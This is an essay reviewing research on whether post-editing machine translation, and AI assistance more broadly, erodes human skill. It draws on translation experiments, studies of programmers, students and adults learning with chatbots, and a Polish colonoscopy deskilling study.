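A year later, *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar experiment with drafts by a large language model. Eight professional translators, most with more than ten years' experience, post-edited eight short news and medical texts from English into Dutch. Each translator worked under all four conditions: plain text, highlights from a trained detector, highlights wherever a language model would have changed the draft, and the same language-model highlights plus the model's suggested corrections.

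Each text contained two planted critical errors, such as a changed negation or a serious omission. Translators fixed 62.5% of them in plain text, about 91% with either kind of highlight, and 84% with suggested corrections. Each percentage is based on only 32 chances to fix an error, so the difference between 91% and 84% may well be luck.

These gains are larger than a real tool would deliver. The detector found only 11 of the 16 planted errors and the language model only 10, so the researchers added the missing highlights by hand. If translators fix 91% of highlighted errors and 62.5% of the rest, a detector that finds 11 of 16 would raise the catch rate to about 82%, provided that people check the unmarked text as carefully as before.

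Neither speed nor overall quality improved under any condition, although only one assessor judged quality. The translators' impressions were again unreliable. Five of the eight thought the highlights made no difference to the errors they found, seven thought the suggested corrections helped them find errors, and six thought the suggestions made them faster.

The most informative result about skill loss is that the same translators fixed far more errors when the errors were highlighted. A highlight shows where to look but not what is wrong, so they could still understand the source and repair the draft. Without highlights, their difficulty was in finding the errors. They may have been paying too little attention, or they may have been weaker at spotting errors unprompted, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

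### Errors that reviewers add

Catch rates don't measure the damage a reviewer does to correct text. Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) counted this damage in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*. Twenty translation students had 45 minutes to post-edit a 127-word German news item on inflation that ChatGPT-4.5 had translated into Spanish. They recorded 132 cases in which the draft contained an error or a student changed something that was already acceptable.

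About half of the 132 cases involved an error by ChatGPT, whether or not a student corrected it. In 21% of the cases a student replaced a correct wording with a wrong one, and in 28% with another correct one. The students trusted fluent sentences whose meaning was slightly off and rewrote sentences that needed no work. All the cases came from twelve students. The other eight left no errors and made no needless changes, but each student had generated their own draft, and the drafts differed a little.

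These students' German was close to an intermediate level, so they do not represent professionals well. But someone who cannot tell which fluent sentences are wrong will plausibly make both mistakes.

Knowing the subject also matters. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French drafts of research abstracts about language technology. Three neural engines had produced the drafts. One group was 16 researchers in the field, and the other was four people with a background in translation or linguistics.

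The researchers corrected 255 of the machine's errors, changed 30 without fixing them and left 68 untouched, a catch rate of 72%. The translators corrected 194, changed 33 without fixing them and left 131 untouched, a catch rate of 54%. The researchers also introduced slightly more new errors, 33 compared with the translators' 26, and were less faithful to the meaning of the source.

The comparison favours the researchers, because the organisers encouraged them to edit their own papers. The researchers knew what each abstract was supposed to say and had a personal interest in getting it right. Even so, the result suggests that a translator who moves from a familiar subject to an unfamiliar one could catch fewer errors without having lost any skill.

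### The pull of the machine's wording

A draft may also influence what the reviewer sees and writes, which psychologists call priming. In *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019) looked for priming in the German department of the European Commission's translation service. There a post-editor corrects the machine's draft, and a reviser then corrects the post-editor's version.

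When a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a term or the style of a sentence, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error in that sentence. Vardaro and colleagues took this as a sign that the machine's output had primed the Commission's experts. In a workshop abstract from the same year, *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing*, they called it "a certain transitivity" between the engine and the post-editors. In their interpretation, a post-editor who replaces a wrong word is still influenced by the draft and tends to choose another unsuitable one.

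A simpler explanation is that some sentences are hard for everyone. In Yamada's study, two engines and two groups of students had trouble with the same two sentences. A sentence full of legal terms could likewise lead both the machine and the post-editor to make mistakes, even if the draft did not influence the post-editor. Asking comparable translators to work on the same sentences without a draft would distinguish between the two explanations.

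How much protection a second reviewer offers depends partly on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. If a post-editor and a reviser each caught 68% of errors, and their misses were unrelated, about 10% of errors would survive both. More would survive if their misses overlapped, because of priming or because some errors are hard to catch. If the reviser caught only half of the errors the post-editor had missed, 16% of all errors would survive.

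In *MT syntactic priming effects on L2 English speakers*, Resende, Cowan and Way (2020) tested priming by machine output more directly, though not in translators. The participants were 19 Brazilians who lived in Dublin and spoke English as a second language. Portuguese has only one way to express a relation such as "the table of the office", while English also allows the more compact "the office table". The participants first translated sentences aloud without help, and used the compact form 33% of the time. They then put pairs of sentences through Google Translate, which always used the compact form, and repeated its output aloud. After each pair, they described a new picture in their own words, and used the compact form 55% of the time.

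Some of that increase may have come from the change of task. In the first part, participants saw a Portuguese sentence whose word order favours "the table of the office". In the second, they saw only a picture and three English words, with instructions to keep the sentence simple. The study also had no group that did both parts without Google Translate.

Even at face value, the experiment shows only that people borrow a sentence pattern immediately after repeating it. The pattern was good English, so the influence arguably helped these speakers. The experiment does not show that people will accept a wrong meaning or change how they translate in the long term.

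### A low score on one day

Without highlights, the professionals in *QE4PE* caught 44% of the planted errors, while Yamada's students caught 68% of the major errors in the neural draft. These rates don't show that the students were better post-editors, because the languages, texts and errors were all different. *QE4PE* included several altered acronyms, for example, that none of the unaided professionals corrected. A catch rate depends on the errors as well as the reviewer, so a low rate on a single day is not evidence of lost skill.

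Sarti and colleagues asked their translators how long they had been post-editing and what share of their work it made up, which ranged from 20% to 100%. Only six people worked without highlights, far too few to check whether the heaviest post-editors missed the most planted errors. Half of the unaided professionals failed to restore the missing negation, but nobody tested them before they began post-editing, so they might have missed it then too.

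## Whether checking a translation takes the same skill as writing one

A post-editor who has stopped translating still checks translations every day. That work keeps the skill of checking in practice if it is separate from the skill of translating. But if checking depends on the ability to translate, the post-editor is no longer practising a skill that checking needs. The invented example of a translator whose skill fades each year relied on the second possibility, because its catch rate fell in proportion to skill.

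Researchers have argued for both views. Robert, Schrijver and Ureel (2023), in *Comparing L2 translation, translation revision, and post-editing competences in translation trainees*, start from translation scholar Anthony Pym's division of translating into two abilities: producing several workable versions of a text, and choosing one of them quickly and with justified confidence. Machine translation does much of the producing and leaves the choosing to the post-editor, so Robert and colleagues at first expected post-editing to resemble revision more than translation. They dropped this prediction in light of Félix do Carmo and Joss Moorkens's argument that post-editing is a form of translation because it has the same purpose and requires advanced reading and writing in two languages.

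The skill needed to check a translation may depend on the quality of the draft. Sulyok (2026), in *Fókuszban a kompetenciák*, cites an argument by Szlávik that post-editing resembles translation when the draft is poor and revision when the draft is good. If so, post-editors have been translating less and revising more as engines have improved. Most of the Hungarian translators in an earlier survey by Sulyok thought that post-editors and revisers need to be able to translate, but nobody had tested this.

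### The same students doing three tasks

In June 2019, Robert and colleagues gave three tasks to 11 master's students at the University of Antwerp. The students were native Dutch speakers and worked into French, their second language. They revised a human translation in which the researchers had planted 13 errors. They post-edited a DeepL draft in which the researchers and a professional translator had agreed on 16 errors. Finally, they translated a third text without a draft. Each text had about 300 words. The students had no internet access, so they could not consult a translation engine.

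For the two checking tasks, the researchers calculated each student's catch rate, which is the share of errors the student corrected. They also calculated the share each student noticed, which includes errors the student changed but did not fix, since replacing one wrong word with another still shows that the student saw a problem. They scored the translations by counting errors, then looked at whether the students who translated best also checked best. In the last two rows of the table, 1 would mean that the two rankings of students were identical and 0 that they were unrelated.

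| | Revising a human translation | Post-editing a DeepL draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed | 66.4% | 48.3% |
| Errors corrected | 62.9% | 25.6% |
| Correlation of translating with noticing | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Correlation of translating with correcting | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Students fixed nearly all the errors they noticed in the human translation, but only about half of those they noticed in the machine draft. The gap between noticing and fixing was widest for errors of meaning and content, of which they noticed 55% and corrected 16%.

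The good translators were clearly better at correcting the machine's errors, but not reliably better at noticing them. Robert and colleagues suggest that revision and post-editing share a core skill, detecting problems, and that the ability to translate helps people solve the problems they have detected. On that account, a post-editor who forgot how to translate would still notice errors but correct them badly. That would be a milder loss than people usually fear, because a post-editor can pass a suspicious sentence to a colleague, while an unnoticed error goes straight to the client.

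A sample of 11 people is too small to support much of this. At that size, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so noticing errors might depend on translation skill as strongly as correcting them does. Robert and colleagues call their results indicative.

In the revision task, however, the better translators did notice more errors. The planted errors were typical mistakes of Flemish students, and a student who avoids such a mistake when translating will probably recognise it in someone else's text. DeepL made different mistakes, and none of the 16 were in spelling or grammar. Translating skill may therefore help people notice mainly the kinds of error they have learned to avoid themselves.

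Students spent 53 minutes on post-editing, compared with almost an hour and a half on each of the other tasks, perhaps because the professor had reminded them how much they still had to do. Those who spent longer on post-editing noticed more errors (a correlation of 0.67), so some of what looks like a separate skill of noticing errors may just be patience.

The students probably struggled with repairs because their French was limited. The professionals in the experiment by van Tellingen and colleagues repaired nearly all the planted errors once highlights showed them where to look. Anyone who notices the missing "not" in the tablet leaflet can put it back. For experienced translators, then, the important question is whether noticing errors depends on translation skill, and the Antwerp data are weakest on that question.

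Even a strong correlation between translating and checking skill would not show whether people need to keep translating to stay good at checking. Students with better French would do both better, and a post-editor who reads French all day might maintain that knowledge without translating.

### How the scoring changes the answer

Robert, Schrijver and Ureel (2022), in *Measuring translation revision competence and post-editing competence in translation trainees*, scored the same students' work in seven ways. The average for post-editing ranged from 16% to 48%, and the average for revision from 47% to 70%. The score that produced the 16% takes account of how serious each error is and subtracts the errors that students introduced:

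score = (weight of errors corrected − weight of errors introduced) ÷ weight of errors present

A critical error has a weight of 3, a shift in meaning 2 and a minor slip 1. Suppose a draft contains one critical error and three minor slips, for a total weight of 6. A post-editor who fixes only the minor slips has a catch rate of 75% but a weighted score of 50%. If the same person also introduces a new critical error, the weighted score drops to zero.

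Scoring revisers differently does not necessarily change which ones rank highest. Peter Arthern, who headed the English translation division at the Council of the European Communities, published a formula for rating revisers in 1983. It counted substantive errors in full, formal errors as a half and unnecessary changes as a third. In 1991 he tried a simpler formula that ignored unnecessary changes and counted all errors equally. The same four revisers ranked highest under both formulas, and the bottom three were almost the same.

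In Antwerp, six of the seven post-editing scores likewise ranked the students in much the same order. The exception was the score for noticing, which correlated reliably with only three of the other six, and with none once the researchers allowed for the time each student took. Researchers will therefore conclude that post-editing is closely tied to translating if they measure corrections, but may conclude that it is not if they measure noticing. The comparison with revision also depends on the score. Students corrected far more errors when revising than when post-editing, but the number they noticed per hour did not differ reliably.

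The score for noticing errors counts any unsuccessful change to a faulty passage as noticing the error, so a student who rewrites everything will score highly even without spotting what is wrong. The students had to justify each change in a comment, and those who gave more correct justifications also scored higher for noticing (a correlation of 0.76). This is some evidence that the score reflects real noticing, although students who make more changes have more opportunities to raise both figures.

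### Beginners, advanced students and professionals

Sulyok compared three first-year master's students, three second-year students and three professional translators. Each translated one English text into Hungarian, post-edited a DeepL draft of another and revised a translation of a third. There was no time limit. Sulyok gave minor errors one point and major errors five, then calculated what share of each draft's error points the participants removed.

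The first-year students made the most errors when translating and left the most uncorrected when post-editing. The second-year students and the professionals overlapped on both tasks, and no group was clearly better or worse at revision. Individuals removed between 6% and 62% of the error points when post-editing, and between 24% and 92% when revising. Eight of the nine participants did better at revision than at post-editing, and the exception was a professional who revised unusually poorly.

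Some people who translated well revised badly, and Sulyok cautiously concludes that the three skills do not develop in parallel. This fits the view that checking is a partly separate skill from translating. But each task used a different text, and an unfamiliar topic could have made one person's revision worse. With three people in a group, one such case can change the group's result.

The mistakes that participants added suggest that checking and translating share at least one skill, understanding the source text. The drafts for post-editing and revision each contained four minor errors of meaning. Five of the nine participants returned a revised text with more than four, and one of those texts had nine. A reviser who damages the meaning of a sentence has probably misunderstood the source, and would have misunderstood it when translating too.

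Sulyok does not report how much post-editing the professionals did in their work, so their results cannot show whether it had affected them.

### Two years of translator training

Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I*, followed master's students at the University of Szeged in Hungary between 2020 and 2024. Some translated a 127-word English abstract on bilingualism without a draft, and others corrected a DeepL draft of it. Of the 57 students who did this at the start of their two-year course, ten translated the abstract again toward the end and thirteen post-edited it again. Lesznyák reports the average number of errors in their finished texts:

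| | Translating, start | Translating, end | Post-editing, start | Post-editing, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.65 | 8.30 | 7.19 | 6.46 |
| Fluency (grammar and spelling) | 5.55 | 5.10 | 4.31 | 2.69 |
| Style | 5.80 | 5.85 | 5.96 | 5.58 |
| Terminology | 3.40 | 3.90 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| All errors | 25.40 | 23.15 | 21.12 | 19.12 |

Both groups finished with about two fewer errors than they started with. The improvement was statistically significant only among the post-editors, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how much they improved. Most of the post-editors' gain was in grammar and spelling. Their accuracy errors fell by only 10%, which could easily be chance, so two years of training did little to reduce the errors that are hardest to see in a fluent draft. The rise in terminology errors is doubtful because the two assessors agreed poorly about which terms were wrong,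 as Lesznyák acknowledges.

Having a machine draft made more difference to accuracy than the training did. Students who translated unaided at the end of the course made more accuracy errors than students who post-edited at the beginning. An employer who looked only at finished texts would see little reason to pay for practice in translating.

This study does not test whether post-editors lose translation skill, or whether trainees who only post-edit fail to acquire it. Its "post-editors" were students who post-edited in the test. They had taken the same kind of translation course as the other students, without specific training in post-editing. No group had trained mainly by correcting drafts, and none had given up translating.

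Lesznyák concludes that learning to translate helps people check translations, and the study offers some evidence for this, since students got better at post-editing without training in it. However, there was no comparison group of students on other English courses, so the improvement may come from two more years of English. Lesznyák reports that the students' reading in English improved over the course while their grammar did not. If better reading explains the progress in post-editing, the outlook for working post-editors is less worrying, because they still read both languages all day.

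Students who could not decide whether the machine's wording was acceptable tended to produce worse texts. Lesznyák considers three explanations. The students may have had too little practice judging machine output, they may have translated too little themselves to know what a good translation looks like, or their command of the language may have been too weak. The first explanation would call for more post-editing in training, and the second for more translating. Researchers could decide between these two explanations by assigning some trainees to translate and others only to correct drafts, then testing everyone on both tasks.

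### Working translators over time

Such an experiment would still cover only trainees, and nobody seems to have followed working translators through years of post-editing. Lesznyák knows of no earlier study that tracked how post-editing competence develops over time, and says such studies are rare even for ordinary translation. The article *Translation competence* describes one of the few on translation, TransComp, which followed 12 translation students for three years and compared them with 10 professionals.

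Lesznyák suggests testing the Szeged students again two or three years after they finish. Their first results would serve as the earlier measurement that studies of professionals lack. The students would have to correct the same DeepL draft from 2020 to keep the difficulty constant, even though translation engines no longer produce drafts like it. Researchers would also need graduates who still translate without a machine, which Lesznyák reports has become marginal in many professional settings.

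## Experiments that take the AI away

Researchers outside translation have run experiments in which they randomly assign people to work with or without an AI assistant, let both groups practise, then remove the assistant and give everyone the same test. Research on post-editing lacks experiments of this kind. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike at the start.

A lower score among people who had the AI still has several possible explanations. They may have learned less than the others, picked up the machine's mistakes, or stopped trying once the help was gone.

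### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None of them had used it before, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, with instructions and web search, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. Half of them also had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that would write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions on concepts, reading code and finding faults.

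The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary from Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size (the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.74, which means the average programmer without AI would outscore roughly three-quarters of those who had it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference may be due to chance.

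The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the part of the quiz closest to a reviewer's job, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they have a plausible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them, whereas the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Both groups had code to read, but only the group without AI got much practice at working out why code failed.

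Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
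| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group that had no AI. But these people chose how to use the assistant, and more capable or more curious programmers may have chosen to ask for explanations. The four people who left the checking to the AI scored lowest and also took the longest. With so few people, this is only weak evidence against giving reviewers an AI to help them check.

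Nine of the AI users typed out the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and they did no better on the quiz than the nine who pasted. If producing something helps people remember it, the benefit evidently doesn't come from typing it.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that people who learn less from each task may still learn as much overall if they get through more tasks. If the quiz scores measure what each task taught, the AI group, which scored three-quarters as much as the others, would have to complete about a third more tasks to catch up. Saving two minutes on a task of less than half an hour allows only about a tenth more. However, Goedecke calculates that the AI users who did not retype code were 25% faster, which would nearly make up the difference. Newer tools that write whole programs would save more time, but Shen and Tamkin expect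 people to learn even less from using them.

The programmers with AI had some idea that they had learned less. They rated their own learning lower than the programmers without AI rated theirs, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

### Giving up sooner

The Trio experiment could not show the loss of an existing skill, because no participant knew Trio beforehand. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that most adults already have. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. Two tested fractions and one tested reading comprehension. Some participants had an assistant, built on GPT-5, that already had the solution to every practice problem, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then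 removed the assistant without warning, and all participants were given three more problems to do alone. Pay did not depend on the answers, and participants could skip any problem without penalty.

| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after having AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
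| Skipped, after having AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Effect size for solving | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |

Liu and colleagues' first experiment exaggerates the effect. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed people who were bad at fractions from the group without AI but not from the group that could ask the AI for answers. This excluded 26% of the group without AI and 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI. The effect shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer distinguishable from chance.

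Adults do not forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so something else must explain the remaining gap. One possible cause is practice, because the group without AI had just worked through eleven problems unaided and seen the correct solution after each mistake. Another is willingness to try. In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in solving, so skipping could account for up to half of the gap if people would have solved the extra problems they skipped.

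Liu and colleagues suggest that once a machine has answered in seconds, working alone feels like more effort than it used to, and that people who always have help never find out what they can do without it. The experiments tested neither explanation. But if the first is right, a reviewer could lose persistence well before losing knowledge. A post-editor who doubts a sentence still has to look up the term or reread the paragraph, and letting the sentence stand is easier.

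How people used the assistant mattered here too, but comparing these groups is risky because people chose how to use it. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. Those who reported not using the assistant solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had one. Ignoring an assistant cannot make people better at fractions than not having it, so the 37 people who ignored it were probably better or keener to begin with, even though an easy three-problem test beforehand had shown no reliable difference. Similar differences may explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

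### Two chatbots in a high school

An experimenter can avoid this sorting by varying the assistant instead of letting people choose how to use it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment in mathematics lessons. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in the fall of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised in the ordinary way, some with a GPT-4 chatbot that would give them the solution, and some with a version that gave hints written by teachers.

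*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that during practice, students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the unrestricted group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had it, while the tutor group scored about the same as those students. The unrestricted group's loss was 0.19 standard deviations, close to the more reliable of the two results on fractions and much smaller than the effect among the programmers.

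Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. Guidance prevented the harm, so similar ideas are worth testing in the software that reviewers use. But it did not measurably improve exam scores, even though the tutor group had more than doubled their practice scores. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have ranked the three groups almost in the wrong order. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

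### Repeating the machine's mistakes

People can also keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a grid had more dark or light cells. Participants had to show in a practice round that they could do this. Some then saw a label beside each grid, supposedly from an AI. The label was right for every mixture of colours except 40% dark and 60% light, where it was always wrong.

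In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten grids with wrong labels, while those working alone misjudged 0.7. The other two experiments removed the AI. In one, 199 people classified 60 grids with or without it and then 25 more on their own. While the AI group had the labels, they got 35% of the 40/60 grids wrong, compared with 6% for the others. Without the labels, the AI group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the others.

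In the last experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in one order or the other. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the 40/60 grids wrong while using it and 33% wrong after it was removed. Those who started alone got 7% wrong, then 37% wrong with the AI, so practising unaided first did not protect them. But forty grids is far less practice than a career provides, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did.

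Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the errors that continued after the AI was removed. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned the AI's error. The results favour learning. Carelessness should have affected judgments of grids with 40% and 60% dark cells alike, since the two were about equally hard, but people who had just lost the AI misjudged only 1 or 2% of those with 60%. When grids had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so no right answer, people who had used the AI also leaned toward the diagnosis it had wrongly given for grids with 40% dark cells. In signal detection terms, their criterion had shifted much more than their sensitivity had fallen.

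This is the clearest laboratory case of what Tsim and colleagues call mis-skilling, and the participants could already do the task when it began. Many knew the AI was fallible. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used it said they had spotted errors in its advice, as did 81% of participants in the third. A post-editor might likewise object to an engine's odd term for the first few weeks and then start using it in translations written from scratch. The later paper *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduces this carry-over. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who interacted repeatedly with a biased AI became more biased in a range of other tasks.

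### When people learn more with AI

These harmful results are not typical of experiments on AI and learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared their own estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and found an average benefit of 0.18 standard deviations. Many of those experiments tested purpose-built tutors or teacher-guided lessons, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots.

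Contractor and Reyes did use ordinary chatbots. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the students could use any AI they liked, and about two-thirds of those did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Both leads amount to 0.27 standard deviations. More students in the AI group cheated on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a third of the initial lead.

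Time pressure may explain why AI helped these students but hurt the programmers. Both groups of students worked for about 33 minutes, so those with AI did not use it to finish early. They wrote less and spent the time reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work quickly. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge that students outside a laboratory often use AI to save time, and could then learn less overall. Post-editors who earn less per word are also under pressure to work quickly.

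Contractor and Reyes also separated students who had the AI explain things from those who had it do the work. While using AI, the second group wrote much better essays than students without it, but they had no advantage a week later when they wrote without it. The knowledge test gave only weak evidence of a difference between the two groups. After a week, students who had sought explanations scored 0.29 standard deviations above those without AI, and students who had the AI do the work scored 0.19 above, but neither lead was statistically significant.

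People can sometimes learn well from seeing a finished answer. In Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), *Coach not crutch*, people practised improving a cover letter with or without an AI tool, then improved another one alone. Those who had used the tool did better, and Contractor and Reyes put the advantage a day later at 0.41 standard deviations. Lira and colleagues found that people who only saw an AI-written letter, without practising, did as well as those who had practised with the tool. However, a language model scored the letters, and it may have given higher scores to a style that people had picked up from another model. Worked solutions can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who saw ChatGPT's help with mathematics problems improved by 17%, compared with under 2% for those who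 had no help.

The best workplace evidence comes from 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Tsipursky recounts that the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with larger gains among the less experienced. When the assistant broke down, agents who had worked with it kept part of the improvement. Access to the assistant was not random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it covers real work. Tsipursky suggests that agents learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and apply the lesson to the next case. Post-editors rarely get such feedback.

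The cover letters and support chats are also alike in that people can learn from a good letter by reading it and can reuse a good reply. Reading a correct program does not teach someone how to find the fault in an incorrect one, nor does seeing the answer to a fraction problem teach them how to reach it. If this is the important difference, a post-editor could keep learning phrases and terms from good drafts while getting little practice at detecting a reversed meaning. In the invented model of a translator's skill, *k*, the value of correcting as practice, would then be high for writing and low for finding errors.

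### From learners to experienced reviewers

Most of this evidence concerns failure to acquire a skill. The programmers were new to Trio, the high-school students were learning mathematics, and the undergraduates had learned almost nothing about their subjects beforehand. The findings therefore apply most directly to a trainee translator who uses machine drafts from the start. They suggest that how much the trainee learns depends heavily on whether the trainee uses the draft as an explanation or as a replacement for the work.

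In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who worked without AI scored higher than those who used it at every level of experience, including among those with seven years or more. Long experience did not make up for skipping the work of learning something new. Experienced translators also have to keep learning, because clients bring new subjects and terminology changes. Those who meet new subjects and terms only through machine drafts could fall behind even if they forget nothing they already knew.

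Liu's adults and Vicente and Matute's participants already had the relevant skill, but a session of less than an hour is too short for a skill to fade from disuse. The sessions instead changed their effort, their recent practice or where they drew the line between two diagnoses. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Such effects might accumulate if repeated over years, or people might adjust to them.

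Another difference is that the assistants in the programming and fractions experiments supplied correct answers, so people who accepted them had nothing to correct. These experiments are closer to the work of a post-editor who mostly approves a good engine's output than to that of one who compares every sentence with the source. Only Vicente and Matute gave people the reviewer's problem, a machine that is usually right but makes consistent errors, and people kept making those errors after the machine was taken away.

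A randomised test of skill loss in experienced professionals would have to run for a year or more. Few employers would agree to have half their staff work that long without a tool that makes them faster.

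## Endoscopists and pilots tested without their automation

Without such a trial, the closest evidence comes from endoscopists and airline pilots, who sometimes work without automation. Some hospitals use an AI detector during only some colonoscopies, and researchers have asked pilots to fly by hand in simulators.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to inspect the lining of the large bowel, looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and removing them. AI detectors mark possible growths on the live video. The standard measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

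This rate doesn't measure the share of adenomas a doctor finds, because nobody knows how many the doctor missed. It can fall because doctors overlook more adenomas or because their patients have fewer. The best-known study of deskilling in medicine found that the rate fell, and doctors still disagree about why.

### Four centres in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the detector switched on automatically on some days and off on others. In their main analysis, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the detector arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first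 100 examinations at each centre after the detector arrived, while the doctors got used to the system.

Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before the detector arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The data are compatible with a true drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

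The later patients were slightly younger (a median of 59 years instead of 62) and included more men (45% instead of 38%). Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so the age difference would lower the detection rate and the sex difference would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and allowed for differences between individual doctors. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times those for the earlier patients. Odds are the chance of finding one divided by the chance of finding none, so this ratio would lower a detection rate of 28.4% to roughly 21.5%. Without adjusting for patients, the ratio was 0.70, so the patient differences the researchers could adjust for explain almost none of the drop.

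The drop was very uneven, as the counts from each centre show:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, detector off | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres that started highest fell furthest, and neither of the two that started lowest improved. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the larger falls could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But regression to the mean should also have raised the results of the two lowest centres.

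Individual doctors differed as well. The five women's adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If working with AI steadily reduced everyone's ability to see adenomas, the losses would probably be more even. But the study had only about 40 earlier examinations per doctor, too few to show much about individuals.

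### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, midway through the later period. The four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that this extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*). The workload probably increased less than it appears to have, because the totals cover only diagnostic examinations, not the screening ones that the centres had stopped doing.

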